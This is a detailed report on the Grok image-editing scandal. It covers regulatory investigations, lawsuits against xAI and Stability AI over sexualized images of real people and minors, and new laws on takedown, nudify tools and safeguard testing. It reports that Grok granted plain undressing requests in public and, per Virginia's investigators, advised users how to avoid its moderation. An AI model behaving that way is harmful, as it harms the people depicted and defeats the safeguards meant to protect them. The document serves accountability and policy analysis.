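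X introduced its first restriction eight days after the surge began, when users had already made nearly all the images counted in the two estimates. On 6 January, Chan reported that users could still get sexualized edits with simple requests. The company controlled the software throughout, so it could have disabled editing of real people's photographs while it worked on a better filter.

### How Google's and OpenAI's tools compared

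According to NPR, Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users reduce the clothing in a photograph to a bikini. When NPR's reporters tried a simple request of this kind in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused it. The free version of Grok returned an error while loading the images, which may have been a block or a fault. This result doesn't show what paying users could do.

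The test was only one request, but it shows that a hosted image generator can remain useful for ordinary editing while refusing an obvious attempt to undress someone. It also suggests that technical capability does not explain why the scandal centred on Grok, since competitors' tools could make similar pictures a few months earlier. The more likely explanation is the combination of a permissive product, a huge social network and automatic publication. Users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots may also have made many such images, but those chatbots did not post them where researchers could count them.

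### The investigations in December 2026

Almost a year after the surge, neither the British nor the EU investigation had reached a decision, and California had announced no outcome. The table shows the latest public status of the main cases.

| Authority | Start | Subject | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January | Whether X protected British users from illegal content | Open, with no provisional finding by 14 October |
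| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | 3 February | Use of personal data by X and xAI in building and running Grok | No finding announced |
| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Pending on 3 December |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | February | X's use of Europeans' personal data | No finding announced |
| California's attorney general | January | Sexual images made with Grok without consent | In talks with xAI in February; no outcome announced |
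| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Whether the companies broke consumer protection law | Lawsuits just filed |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its formal investigation a week later. In February and March its researchers audited X and Grok's account there, as Digital Policy Alert (2026) records. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator then found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes open pornography on X. X corrected this, and in October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, such as intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. The age-check fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports that prompted the investigation, so correcting it did not resolve them.

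If Ofcom finds against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply. In October it promised another update by the end of the year.

Even a fine might not affect the standalone Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography publishers. An image that a chatbot makes privately for one user usually falls outside the act unless it is pornographic, in which case the provider must check the user's age. Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app, although it was considering whether to investigate the app's age checks. xAI had already added restrictions to Grok on X, where the act applied most clearly,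 but not to the standalone app.

Data protection law may close part of that gap. Altering a photograph of an identifiable person involves personal data as soon as someone uploads the original, even if no one shares the result. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European authorities came to treat Grok's images as potentially unlawful uses of personal data, as well as content for moderators to remove. Britain's data protection regulator is examining both how xAI developed Grok and how people used it. The Irish inquiry covers whether X built in data protection from the start and assessed the effects beforehand.

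The EU's main case also concerns what X did before launch. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) asks whether X should have sent officials a special risk report before adding Grok's features to its service. Vergnolle considers Grok either part of X or a related system, and X would have had to assess it in both cases, though X might argue that it was a separate product. The Commission had not decided the question by 3 December, in the same week that a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect. A decision would determine whether a social network that adds an image generator can leave the riskiest new feature out of its own assessment.

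California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in the week after X's first restriction. On 16 January he demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of these images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A month later he was still seeking confirmation that it had done so, and he told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility.

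Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and others in November under consumer protection law, challenging how the companies designed and sold Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," according to the complaint. The states still have to prove this, and internal documents about the launch could be important evidence. The pupils' class action against the company raises some of the same questions about design.

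The company's public replies have changed more in tone than in substance. In early January, xAI answered Chan's request for comment with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". X said that it removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with the police, and repeated Musk's warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as anyone who uploaded it. In November, SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

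Both replies put the blame mainly on users. Users did make the requests, and some may have committed crimes. But in early January they hardly needed to look for a weakness, because Grok's account was granting plain requests in public. "Promptly" also overstates how quickly the company acted. It took eight days to impose a first restriction, then kept offering the feature to paying customers for most of another week.

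### National blocks and a private claim

Some governments used faster measures. On 2 January, India gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content and ordered it to review how Grok worked. The deadline passed without a public update. Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include the deepfakes. Malaysia's communications regulator began investigating both X and individual users.

Indonesia and Malaysia also temporarily blocked Grok. NPR includes Britain among the countries that imposed a ban, but Ofcom's account of its case doesn't mention one. Ofcom would need a court order to block a site, and in February it said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on free expression. By July, NPR was describing the bans in the past tense. They may have added to the pressure on xAI, but too much else happened at the same time to measure their separate effect.

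Users prompted Grok to make sexualized images of Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, after she criticized Musk and the chatbot. In June 2026 she brought a claim in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, seeking damages and an acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully. In July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her, Stanciuc reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

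Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible, so the case could help settle how far a developer is liable for what users make with its product. The order she seeks would protect only her, but to comply, xAI would have to either recognize her face in every photograph users upload or stop Grok from sexualizing photographs of any real person. The second option would be simpler and would also protect people who can't afford to go to the High Court.

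## The lawsuit against xAI and Stability AI

In March 2026, three Tennessee students sued xAI over sexualized images that a friend of one of them had allegedly made with a phone app. In July, their lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the app relied on the company's tools. In most school cases, the images can be traced to an app at most, so this lawsuit is the best available example of what tracing an image to a model requires, although the plaintiffs have not yet publicly traced these images to one.

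### From the photographs to the app

The pupils' account comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, filed in federal court in San José, California. On 6 December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user told one pupil that someone she knew had posted sexual images of her on Discord. The user then sent her a link to that person's Discord server, which held pictures and videos of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she recognized from her school.

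The source pictures were ordinary and included her yearbook photograph, one from a school homecoming event and one with her family. The friend had persuaded her to send him some photographs, and he seems to have taken those of other girls from social media.

The pupil began alerting the other families. In late December, police arrested the friend and searched his phone. An investigator said the friend had used Telegram group chats with hundreds of members to trade her images for sexual material showing other children. The other two plaintiffs learned in February that he had altered their photographs too. NCMEC now has digital fingerprints of the files and will notify the plaintiffs whenever a copy turns up in a criminal case.

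### Two models for one app

The evidence linking the app to xAI comes from the police, who told one plaintiff's mother that the friend had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone. According to *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026), he did not use Grok's own chatbot or X. The lawyers also allege that the app's operator bought access to Grok and that xAI's servers made the images. They make these claims "on information and belief", meaning that they believe them but can't yet prove them. They do not name the app or explain how the police identified the model.

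The lawyers cite a service that lets other companies build on xAI's image generator, but xAI announced it on 28 January 2026, a month after the arrest. Some customers may have had access earlier, but the announcement doesn't show that this app's operator did. The lawyers also date the images to after 28 July 2025, when xAI released Grok Imagine, but that assumes Grok made them. The source photographs are better evidence of when the images were made. One was taken at the homecoming event in September and another apparently in October, so the friend made at least some of the images that autumn. By then he could have used an app built on either company's models.

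The July amendment, as quoted by Michigan Public, added that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". The March complaint had made almost the same claim about Grok. Both could be true, because an app can send some requests to xAI and handle others with a downloaded model. The police or the lawyers may also have initially identified the wrong model. American courts let plaintiffs plead alternatives before knowing which is right, so the change doesn't discredit the lawsuit, but it is a reason not to treat the March identification as established.

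Several kinds of evidence could settle the question.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show about xAI | What it could show about Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seized phone | Police | Which app the friend used, when, and perhaps how he paid | The same, but probably not which model ran on the app's servers |
| Contracts and bills | The app's operator; xAI | Whether the operator bought access to Grok | Little, because anyone can download the weights without buying access |
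| Logs of requests and results | The operator; xAI | Whether Grok produced a particular file | Whether the operator's own computers produced it |
| Model files | The operator | Little, if the model ran on xAI's servers | Which version of Stable Diffusion the app used, and whether someone had altered it |
| Watermarks and information stored in the image | Anyone with the original file | Little, because xAI had not adopted a standard watermark | Possibly the model's name, if the software recorded it and nobody removed it |

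The plaintiffs say the images carried no label identifying them as AI-made. Huo reports that Google and OpenAI put digital watermarks in their images, so the absence of a watermark would be weak evidence that the images did not come from either company. It would not help show whether they came from xAI or Stability AI.

xAI could confirm or refute much of the claim against it from its own records, provided it kept them. Stability AI normally has no such records for downloaded models, so the plaintiffs may need evidence from an app operator who is not a defendant and could be abroad. The exact version also matters. If the app used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI can repeat its argument that Runway released that model.

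### One tip and about 7,000 images

The two plaintiffs who joined in July allege that adults used Grok directly, so their link to xAI is simpler. A Wisconsin plaintiff says a classmate's adult relative altered a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation. A Wyoming woman in her twenties says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11.

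CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that, according to the amended complaint, xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about the Wyoming case, in February 2026. The complaint says the tip contained the original, lawful photograph but none of the generated images. The plaintiff also alleges that xAI left out the user's IP address, which can help police locate an internet connection, and did not provide it when investigators repeatedly asked. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say this delayed the investigation for weeks. The stepfather died two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal trial will test this account. xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

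The tip is useful evidence of which model he used. If xAI reported a request to Grok, it can hardly deny that Grok received it. But sending only one tip was not necessarily illegal, since one report can cover many images and a company's duty to report depends on what it knows.

Federal law requires an online service to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The law does not require companies to search for such material, and it largely lets them decide what to include in a report, such as the user's identity, the IP address and the images. Michigan Public quotes a March report in which NCMEC complained that many companies' reports lacked "sufficient or actionable information" because the law did not require it.

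A company could therefore comply with this law by sending a tip that is almost useless to the police. The company would have to obey a valid subpoena or warrant, but the public accounts of the Wyoming case mention only requests.

xAI's logs could show whether its filters missed the other images or whether staff knew about them and did not report them. A failure to detect the images would support the claim that Grok's design was unsafe. Knowingly failing to report them could break the reporting law.

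xAI seems to have often filed incomplete reports. Oregon's lawsuit cites data given to Congress on more than 135,000 reports that the company filed with NCMEC beginning in 2025. Fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information for investigators to act on (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The pupils' lawyers say 90% of xAI's reports were not actionable, which is probably the same finding.

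Oregon also points out that xAI and X together filed 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation in January 2026, up from 116,850 in December. The increase coincided with the surge in Grok's image editing, but the reports cover all kinds of exploitation, and better detection would also have raised the total.

### The claims against the companies

The March complaint has thirteen counts. Three rely on Masha's Law, which allows victims of federal child pornography offences to sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. Those offences cover innocent photographs altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual way.

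The plaintiffs argue that xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed the images. The friend uploaded lawful photographs, which became illegal only when Grok altered them on xAI's servers. Users choose what to request, but they don't control how the model produces the picture. The lawyers estimate that the class includes at least thousands of people, and fixed damages would be $150 million for every thousand members.

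These offences also require knowledge, which may be the hardest part to prove. The lawyers cite *Doe v. Boland*, in which an appeals court in 2012 upheld awards of $150,000 to each of two children whose innocent photographs a lawyer had altered. The case supports the argument that altering a photograph is enough. But that lawyer made the pictures himself and knew what they showed, whereas Grok answers requests automatically. A court might decide that knowing some users will misuse a product is not the same as knowingly producing a particular image.

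The product design claims avoid some of this difficulty. The strict liability claim depends on whether Grok was unreasonably dangerous, even if xAI was careful. The negligence claim depends on whether xAI took reasonable care. The plaintiffs say xAI could have filtered its training data, checked requests and results, and hired outsiders to test the model before release. In their March statement, the lawyers at Lieff Cabraser also allege that xAI instructed Grok to assume good intent in some requests that mentioned young people. If internal documents confirm this, the instruction would be more specific evidence of a bad design choice than the number of images Grok produced.

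In their public nuisance claim, the plaintiffs argue that the images harm the public as well as them. The claim supports their request for a court order requiring better safeguards, which could protect children who never join a lawsuit.

If the app's operator ran the model on computers other than Stability AI's, the argument that the developer produced the images doesn't fit the company well. The claims about design and negligence fit better. The plaintiffs say Stability AI trained early models on data containing abuse images, then weakened the safeguards it had introduced with version 2.

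CyberScoop reports an allegation that Stability AI knew about the abuse images when it released its first model. Stanford's findings came later, so the plaintiffs need other evidence of what the company knew. Their evidence that it understood the wider risk is stronger, because its founder warned in 2022 against combining children and sexual content in an open model.

Even then, the plaintiffs would have to connect that decision to their own images. Someone may have retrained the model before the app used it, and Stability AI could then argue that its original product did not cause the harm. The company told NPR that it had "implemented robust safeguards" and rejected any suggestion that safety was not a top priority.

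### User responsibility and platform immunity

According to Silverman, xAI said in its November statement that users had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards.

The company has also made this argument in court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had broken its terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. He had been arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the suit, which seeks damages, is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports that the company was suing at least two people by late November.

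xAI can consistently sue a user while being sued itself, though Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out the irony in its title. A user can be guilty of a crime while the developer is liable for an unsafe product. Suing users could help xAI if it shows that they had to defeat strong safeguards, but could hurt it if they needed little effort. According to Claims Journal, Virginia's investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent and say the chatbot advised users on how to avoid it.

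The terms of service are also a poor defence in the Tennessee case. The friend used another company's app, so he may never have accepted xAI's terms, and the pupils could become victims without using Grok. If xAI supplied the app, its contract with the operator would be more relevant, especially whether the contract banned sexual images and whether xAI enforced the ban.

The terms may not bind even direct users. In a separate privacy case, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

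xAI could also try to rely on Section 230, a 1996 American law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. xAI might argue that the user provided both the photograph and the request. The plaintiffs' likely reply is that Grok created the illegal part of the picture, and the law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create.

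In 2018 Congress made an exception to Section 230 for some civil trafficking claims, which may help explain why the plaintiffs also accuse xAI of profiting from a trafficking venture. But the federal appeals court that covers California requires them to prove that xAI's own conduct violated the criminal trafficking law. In 2021 the same court allowed a product design claim against Snapchat's owner because the claim did not depend on treating the company as a publisher. That ruling may help the plaintiffs more than the trafficking exception does.

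In the British MP's case, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI images cannot breach someone's privacy. That defence would be weak against the pupils, who say they could not tell the images from real ones. The American offence also depends on whether the child is identifiable, not on whether viewers think the picture is real.

### The claim that Grok learned from abuse images

On 26 August 2026 a survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed a separate proposed class action against xAI. She alleges that the company trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok then generated new ones in her likeness, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). She wants a court to order xAI to destroy all the abuse material it allegedly generated.

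The suit also alleges that xAI reuses the abusive images Grok generates as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If so, images that users request now could influence later versions of the model.

A new picture that resembles the survivor would not prove that xAI trained on images of her, because a user could have uploaded her photograph. A hash match between her known images and xAI's training data would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that the company had collected an image. Training records could then show whether the company used it. Finding no match would be less conclusive, especially if xAI had already deleted some data.

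Adult women in an earlier class action make a different claim about training data. They say Grok could not have made deepfakes if xAI had filtered out sexual and abusive images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. This claim is probably too strong, since Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce nudity after Stability AI filtered its training data.

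### Criminal liability for publishing weights

The American lawsuits seek money and court orders, whereas *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines a developer's personal criminal liability under German law. Computer scientists designed realistic scenarios, and public prosecutors and legal scholars led the legal analysis of them.

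In Germany, when someone publishes a model that anyone can download and a user deliberately generates abuse images with it, the user is normally the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime, even though the images were made on someone else's computer, but publishing the weights doesn't automatically make that person a criminal.

The main issue is intent. German law can treat people as acting intentionally if they recognize that a crime may result and accept that possibility, even if it isn't their aim. Carelessness is punishable only where a statute specifically provides for it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say the assessment of intent may depend on the developer's expertise, the model's purpose, its moderation and whether the service helps users share their images. A developer who builds a tool for nude images and ignores obvious abuse would be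 more likely to be found to have acted intentionally than one who publishes a model for generating furniture images with sensible safeguards.

Only individuals can be criminally liable under German law, so prosecutors would pursue a company's legal representative rather than the company. An independent developer or a researcher who publishes a model could also be liable. The analysis is not a court ruling, and it does not directly apply to the California lawsuit, where the plaintiffs can sue companies and some of their claims require only negligence.

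### The rulings so far

No court appears to have published a ruling yet on whether the pupils' claims against xAI or Stability AI are valid. The most relevant decisions come from the adult women's class action, also in federal court in San José. xAI asked the judge to move that case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests.

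On 30 July the court had also allowed the women to remain anonymous, finding their fears of threats and retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Without anonymity, victims might have to attach their real names to the images to sue.

xAI has had more success elsewhere. A federal judge in New York refused to halt the transfer to Texas of another woman's lawsuit over nude images, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports. The company has also sued the mother of one of Musk's children in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

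More than a dozen lawsuits by individuals are pending over Grok's images, according to Claims Journal. Another child's family brought one of them in Arkansas, their lawyers at Potts Law Firm announced. The rulings on location and anonymity affect how easily victims can pursue these cases, but they do not decide who is responsible for the images. They also have not required xAI to hand over the records that could show whether Grok made the Tennessee pupils' images.

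## Laws on takedown, tools and testing

The lawsuits over Grok rely mostly on older laws about abuse images, unsafe products and privacy. Since 2025, legislators have also passed laws to address AI-made sexual images. American platforms must now remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain, the EU and several American states have banned some of the tools that make such images, and Britain also plans to let authorized organizations test whether AI models can make them. Most of these laws have applied for only a few months, and one of the broadest, in Minnesota, is on hold.

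### Removal within 48 hours

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. This ban took effect immediately, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platforms' duties under the act began a year later, on 19 May 2026. The act also covers images of children, but only if the child is identifiable.

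Platforms must offer a clear way to request removal. After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. FTC guidance (2026) suggests giving each request a number so victims can follow its progress.

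The duty applies to websites and apps that provide a forum for user content, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. The FTC counts messaging apps among them, so the act can cover at least some private chats. But a nudify service that sends a picture only to its customer probably isn't covered, because it doesn't provide a forum.

The main difficulty with private chats is that victims have to know about an image before they can request its removal. In Lancaster, the girls could not have asked Discord to remove pictures they did not know two boys were exchanging. Removing an image from a chat also leaves any copy a pupil saved on a phone. If that pupil posts it on another platform, the victim has to make a new request. Even on the same platform, a cropped version may not count as an identical copy, although perceptual fingerprints could help the platform find it.

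The act also gives victims no clear way to have a model removed. If someone uploads an add-on file trained on a pupil's face and she reports it, the platform has to check her claim without running the file. Mai and colleagues cite research suggesting that a platform might be able to compare a reference photograph with the file's weights, but no established procedure exists.

Britain is combining removal on request with a duty to search. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides for a 48-hour limit on removal, much like the American one. In November, Ofcom completed rules that would require large platforms to search for child abuse images, including ones that nobody has identified before. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The required search would cover only content that users share publicly, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning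 out of new child safety rules*.

Ofcom's guidance lets platforms rely on signs such as an encrypted group's picture, its description or coded terms known to the police. These signs could expose a group set up to trade abuse images, but an ordinary class chat would seldom show any of them. Ofcom says it has no power to require scanning on people's own devices.

### Early results and wrongful removal

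The FTC promised to enforce the removal duty "vigorously", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the duty began. It also opened a complaint website, which it publicized again in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a case against a platform under the act.

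To judge how quickly and reliably platforms remove images, the FTC would need the time from each request to removal, the share of requests that platforms refused, and how often the same image returned. Letters and a complaints page do not provide these figures, but platforms should already have many of them, because the FTC expects platforms to be ready to show that they comply.

There is firmer evidence that prosecutors are using the criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act. In September 2026, a court sentenced an Ohio man to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the act, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices, and he had posted AI-generated images of boys from his community. Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes, so the federal act filled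 a gap.

The man had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the length of his sentence is weak evidence of what the act adds by itself. His case is also very different from that of a fourteen-year-old who alters a classmate's photograph. Pennsylvania could already charge the Lancaster boys under its own laws.

Critics worry that the 48-hour limit will lead platforms to remove lawful content. Cole notes that advocates for online speech see potential for misuse and censorship. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving a covered image up, so they have good reason to delete anything doubtful. People could also file false requests to silence someone they dislike.

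The best reply is that a platform can usually restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but it can't undo the spread of a fake nude through a school. This argument is weaker for news or political satire, which may lose its value within a day. Quick appeals would help, as would figures on how many removed images platforms later restored.

### Why models needed their own laws

A takedown law does not remove the tool that made the images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make it a crime to create or possess an intimate image. Prosecutors might try to apply existing laws on abuse images to a model itself. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, so people can't avoid the law by keeping pictures in a zip file.

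Model weights don't fit that rule well, because they don't unpack into particular pictures. Researchers can sometimes recover a training picture from a model, but Mai and colleagues cite a study that tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training examples and found only 109 near copies. Add-on files trained on a few pictures may retain more, though researchers have studied them less.

Britain therefore legislated against the tools themselves. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it illegal to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A thing can be a program, a file or a service. As an example of what the act is meant to stop, the government's factsheet cites a webpage linking to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. In August 2026, however, the official text still marked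 this offence as not in force.

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the same act has made it a separate offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. This offence may help pupils more than the other one. Providers generally market nudify apps for pictures of adults, but the same apps work on a photograph of a fifteen-year-old, so removing an app to prevent its use on adults also prevents its use on children.

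The offence also covers British companies that act abroad, so a business like the British one that Australia's regulator warned in 2025 could commit it by continuing to supply nudify services to other countries. Foreign operators are harder to reach. Websites that store other people's files commit no offence if they don't know that a file is a prohibited tool and remove it promptly once they find out. This means model-sharing platforms aren't liable for every upload, but it gives them little reason to check what a generically named file does.

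### Intent, function and safeguards

Legislators have to decide what makes a tool illegal, since software that can redraw a shirt can often redraw the body under it.

Some laws regulate tools based on the maker's intent. Mai and colleagues explain that Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and that the act also covers adult images. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute a tool designed for creating CSAM. These laws don't cover general-purpose software, but an operator may be able to avoid them by adding other features or giving the product an innocent description. "Sole intent" is an especially narrow standard, because the operator of a nudify service that also changes hairstyles can claim a second purpose.

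The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars the owner of a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means adding an intimate body part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person depicted. The ban applies whatever the maker's purpose. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses.

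The Minnesota law exempts software that takes substantial technical or artistic skill to use. This protects traditional photo editors and focuses the law on ease of access, which seems to matter most in schools. The law makes no exception when the person depicted consents or when the company tried to prevent the image.

A third approach is to ask whether the company took reasonable precautions. Britain's offence covering images of adults includes a version of this, although Mai and colleagues describe British law as based on intent. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating these images, so claiming another purpose is not enough to avoid conviction. The defendant can still avoid it by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without consent.

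Suppose a company makes an image editor that redraws any part of a photograph from a written instruction. The company advertises it for changing backgrounds, hairstyles and outfits, but it can also replace clothing with a naked body. The table compares the likely results under each test for three versions of the editor.

| Test | Hosted, with no checks | Hosted, with checks that a few users defeat | Weights published, with a removable filter |
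|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (Texas, Tennessee) | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Function (Minnesota) | Banned | Possibly banned, because good checks are no defence | Banned if easy to use; exempt if it requires substantial skill |
| Reasonable safeguards alone | Banned | Probably allowed | Depends on what the developer did before release |
| British adult offence | Unclear, because the editor has an ordinary purpose | Probably allowed | Unclear |

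The second version is the hardest case for Minnesota's approach. A court might decide that a company has not "allowed" something it worked hard to block, but the statute does not specify this. Intent tests have the opposite weakness, since they would probably permit even the first version, which any pupil could use to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

The British offence might also permit the first version. If a reasonable person would regard the editor as an ordinary photo tool, the company never has to show what precautions it took. A law that required reasonable safeguards would cover even an ordinary photo tool. The British offence might apply if the company learned that many customers were making fake nudes and began advertising to them.

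Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a legal test of its safeguards has to focus on the period before release. A court would therefore have more reason to ask whether the developer filtered the training data and tested how easily retraining restored the model's ability to produce sexualized images of minors.

Mai and colleagues cite a study that shows how many companies the choice of test could affect. Researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face into a nude image. Of these, 70%, or roughly 108, complied, and the other 30% refused because of some kind of safeguard. An intent test might miss many of the services that complied, because they could say they intended their product for something else. The refusals show that safeguards are practical for this type of service, but they don't show how well those safeguards withstand a determined user.

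Proving intent is also difficult when police find a model with no advertisements, prompts or saved pictures. Mai and colleagues suggest measuring how readily the model produces sexual images compared with other content, or how much easier it makes producing them than the base model did. Neither measure is established for image generators. Someone can also combine a general editor with an add-on file of a particular person, so no single component looks like an abuse tool. Britain's wording may help because it covers things made for "facilitating" the creation of these images.

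### The challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's law passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with all but one lawmaker in support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI had sued five days earlier, arguing that the law was an overbroad restriction on speech, and the US Justice Department later filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

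Opposition to the law extends beyond companies that sell such tools. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok's conduct but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional." The lack of a consent exception strengthens that objection, because a service breaks the law even when it makes a fake nude of an adult at that adult's own request, which harms nobody. MultiState, in *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, also expected a constitutional challenge because the law regulates access to software instead of directly punishing unlawful conduct.

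Minnesota replies that it acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made by products like Grok Imagine, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He found that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. But his decision rested mainly on xAI's delay in suing and failure to show irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains, so it did not settle the free-speech question.

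On 2 October, the federal appeals court paused enforcement while it considers xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it doesn't settle the question either. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, although xAI had asked the district court to stop enforcement only against xAI.

In its appeal, xAI said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. Those protections are no defence under Minnesota's law, but a safeguards test would make them the central issue and require xAI to produce evidence of them. Adding a consent exception and a defence for reasonable precautions would answer much of the complaint that the law is too broad, but it would also give large companies more to argue about in court.

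Cole reports that in August a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse material that shows no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. The ruling does not protect a pupil who alters a classmate's photograph, but it might make banning possession of a model that generates images only of invented children harder.

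### Permission to test

A law that requires reasonable safeguards works much better if companies can check whether those safeguards work. A memorandum published by UK Parliament supports the British testing defence on these grounds, noting that without it developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail. An earlier draft would have allowed tests only to investigate child abuse image generators. The government replaced it with a broader power that also covers other prohibited material, including some intimate images of adults.

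The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects testers only after the government makes regulations and then authorizes particular organizations. The government can impose conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. Authorized testers could investigate whether a tool was built to make abuse images and whether an ordinary tool can make them. The scheme was not yet operating when Mai and colleagues wrote in November.

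The protection for testers may also need to cover more offences. The act lists the offences from which regulations can protect testers, but omits the new offence of making or adapting a tool for fake nudes of adults. Kamachee and colleagues advise testing models after retraining. A laboratory that did this using adult images might have to rely on the ordinary defence of having taken all reasonable steps. Ministers can add offences to the list without a new act.

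The United States has no comparable national scheme, and Arkansas exempts testers only from state charges. An American company can legally test whether its model undresses consenting adults, but not whether it produces child abuse images.

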